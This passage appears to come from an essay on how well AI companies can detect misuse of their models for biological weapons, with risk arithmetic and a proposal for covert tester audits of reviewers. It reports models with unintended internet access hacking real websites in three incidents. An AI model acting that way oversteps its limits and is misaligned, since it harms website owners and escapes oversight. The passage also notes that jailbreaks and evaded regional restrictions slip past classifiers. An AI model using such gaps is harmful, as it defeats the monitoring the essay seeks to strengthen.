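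Neither company has reported that anyone used its models to make a biological weapon. This offers little reassurance, because such attempts are rare and hard to detect.

Even with no safeguards, a few quiet years would be likely. Mowshowitz pointed out that very few people want to carry out such an attack, and that nobody may try until well after AI has made it possible. Anthropic's August report treats a chance of 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year, as a high estimate for a catastrophe from a novel biological weapon. Mowshowitz thought the risk was higher than that even without AI. Suppose that 0.2% is right and that unsafe AI models would make such a catastrophe ten times as likely. The chance of getting through the 18 months from May 2025 to November 2026 without one would be:

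- 99.7% if the models added no risk
- 97% if they multiplied the risk by ten

The two cases would look almost the same, so a quiet 18 months can hardly distinguish between them. Attempts are more common than catastrophes, so counting them would give better evidence. But an attempt can take months, may fail unnoticed in a laboratory, and may leave no sign that a model was involved.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because the better an attack works, the less likely it is to appear in the record. Anthropic discovered the hidden platform because a classifier blocked a request, and it banned the toxin researchers because they had evaded regional restrictions. A user in a supported country with a working jailbreak would trigger neither the block nor the ban.

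Reports can also be missing because monitoring failed, as happened on the feedback platforms. Mowshowitz described another case in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records.

The companies could measure how much misuse they would detect by having testers simulate realistic misuse through ordinary accounts over several weeks, without telling the staff who review suspicious users. If reviewers caught 18 of 20 testers, a year in which they found no real cases would be much stronger evidence that misuse was rare than if they had caught only two.
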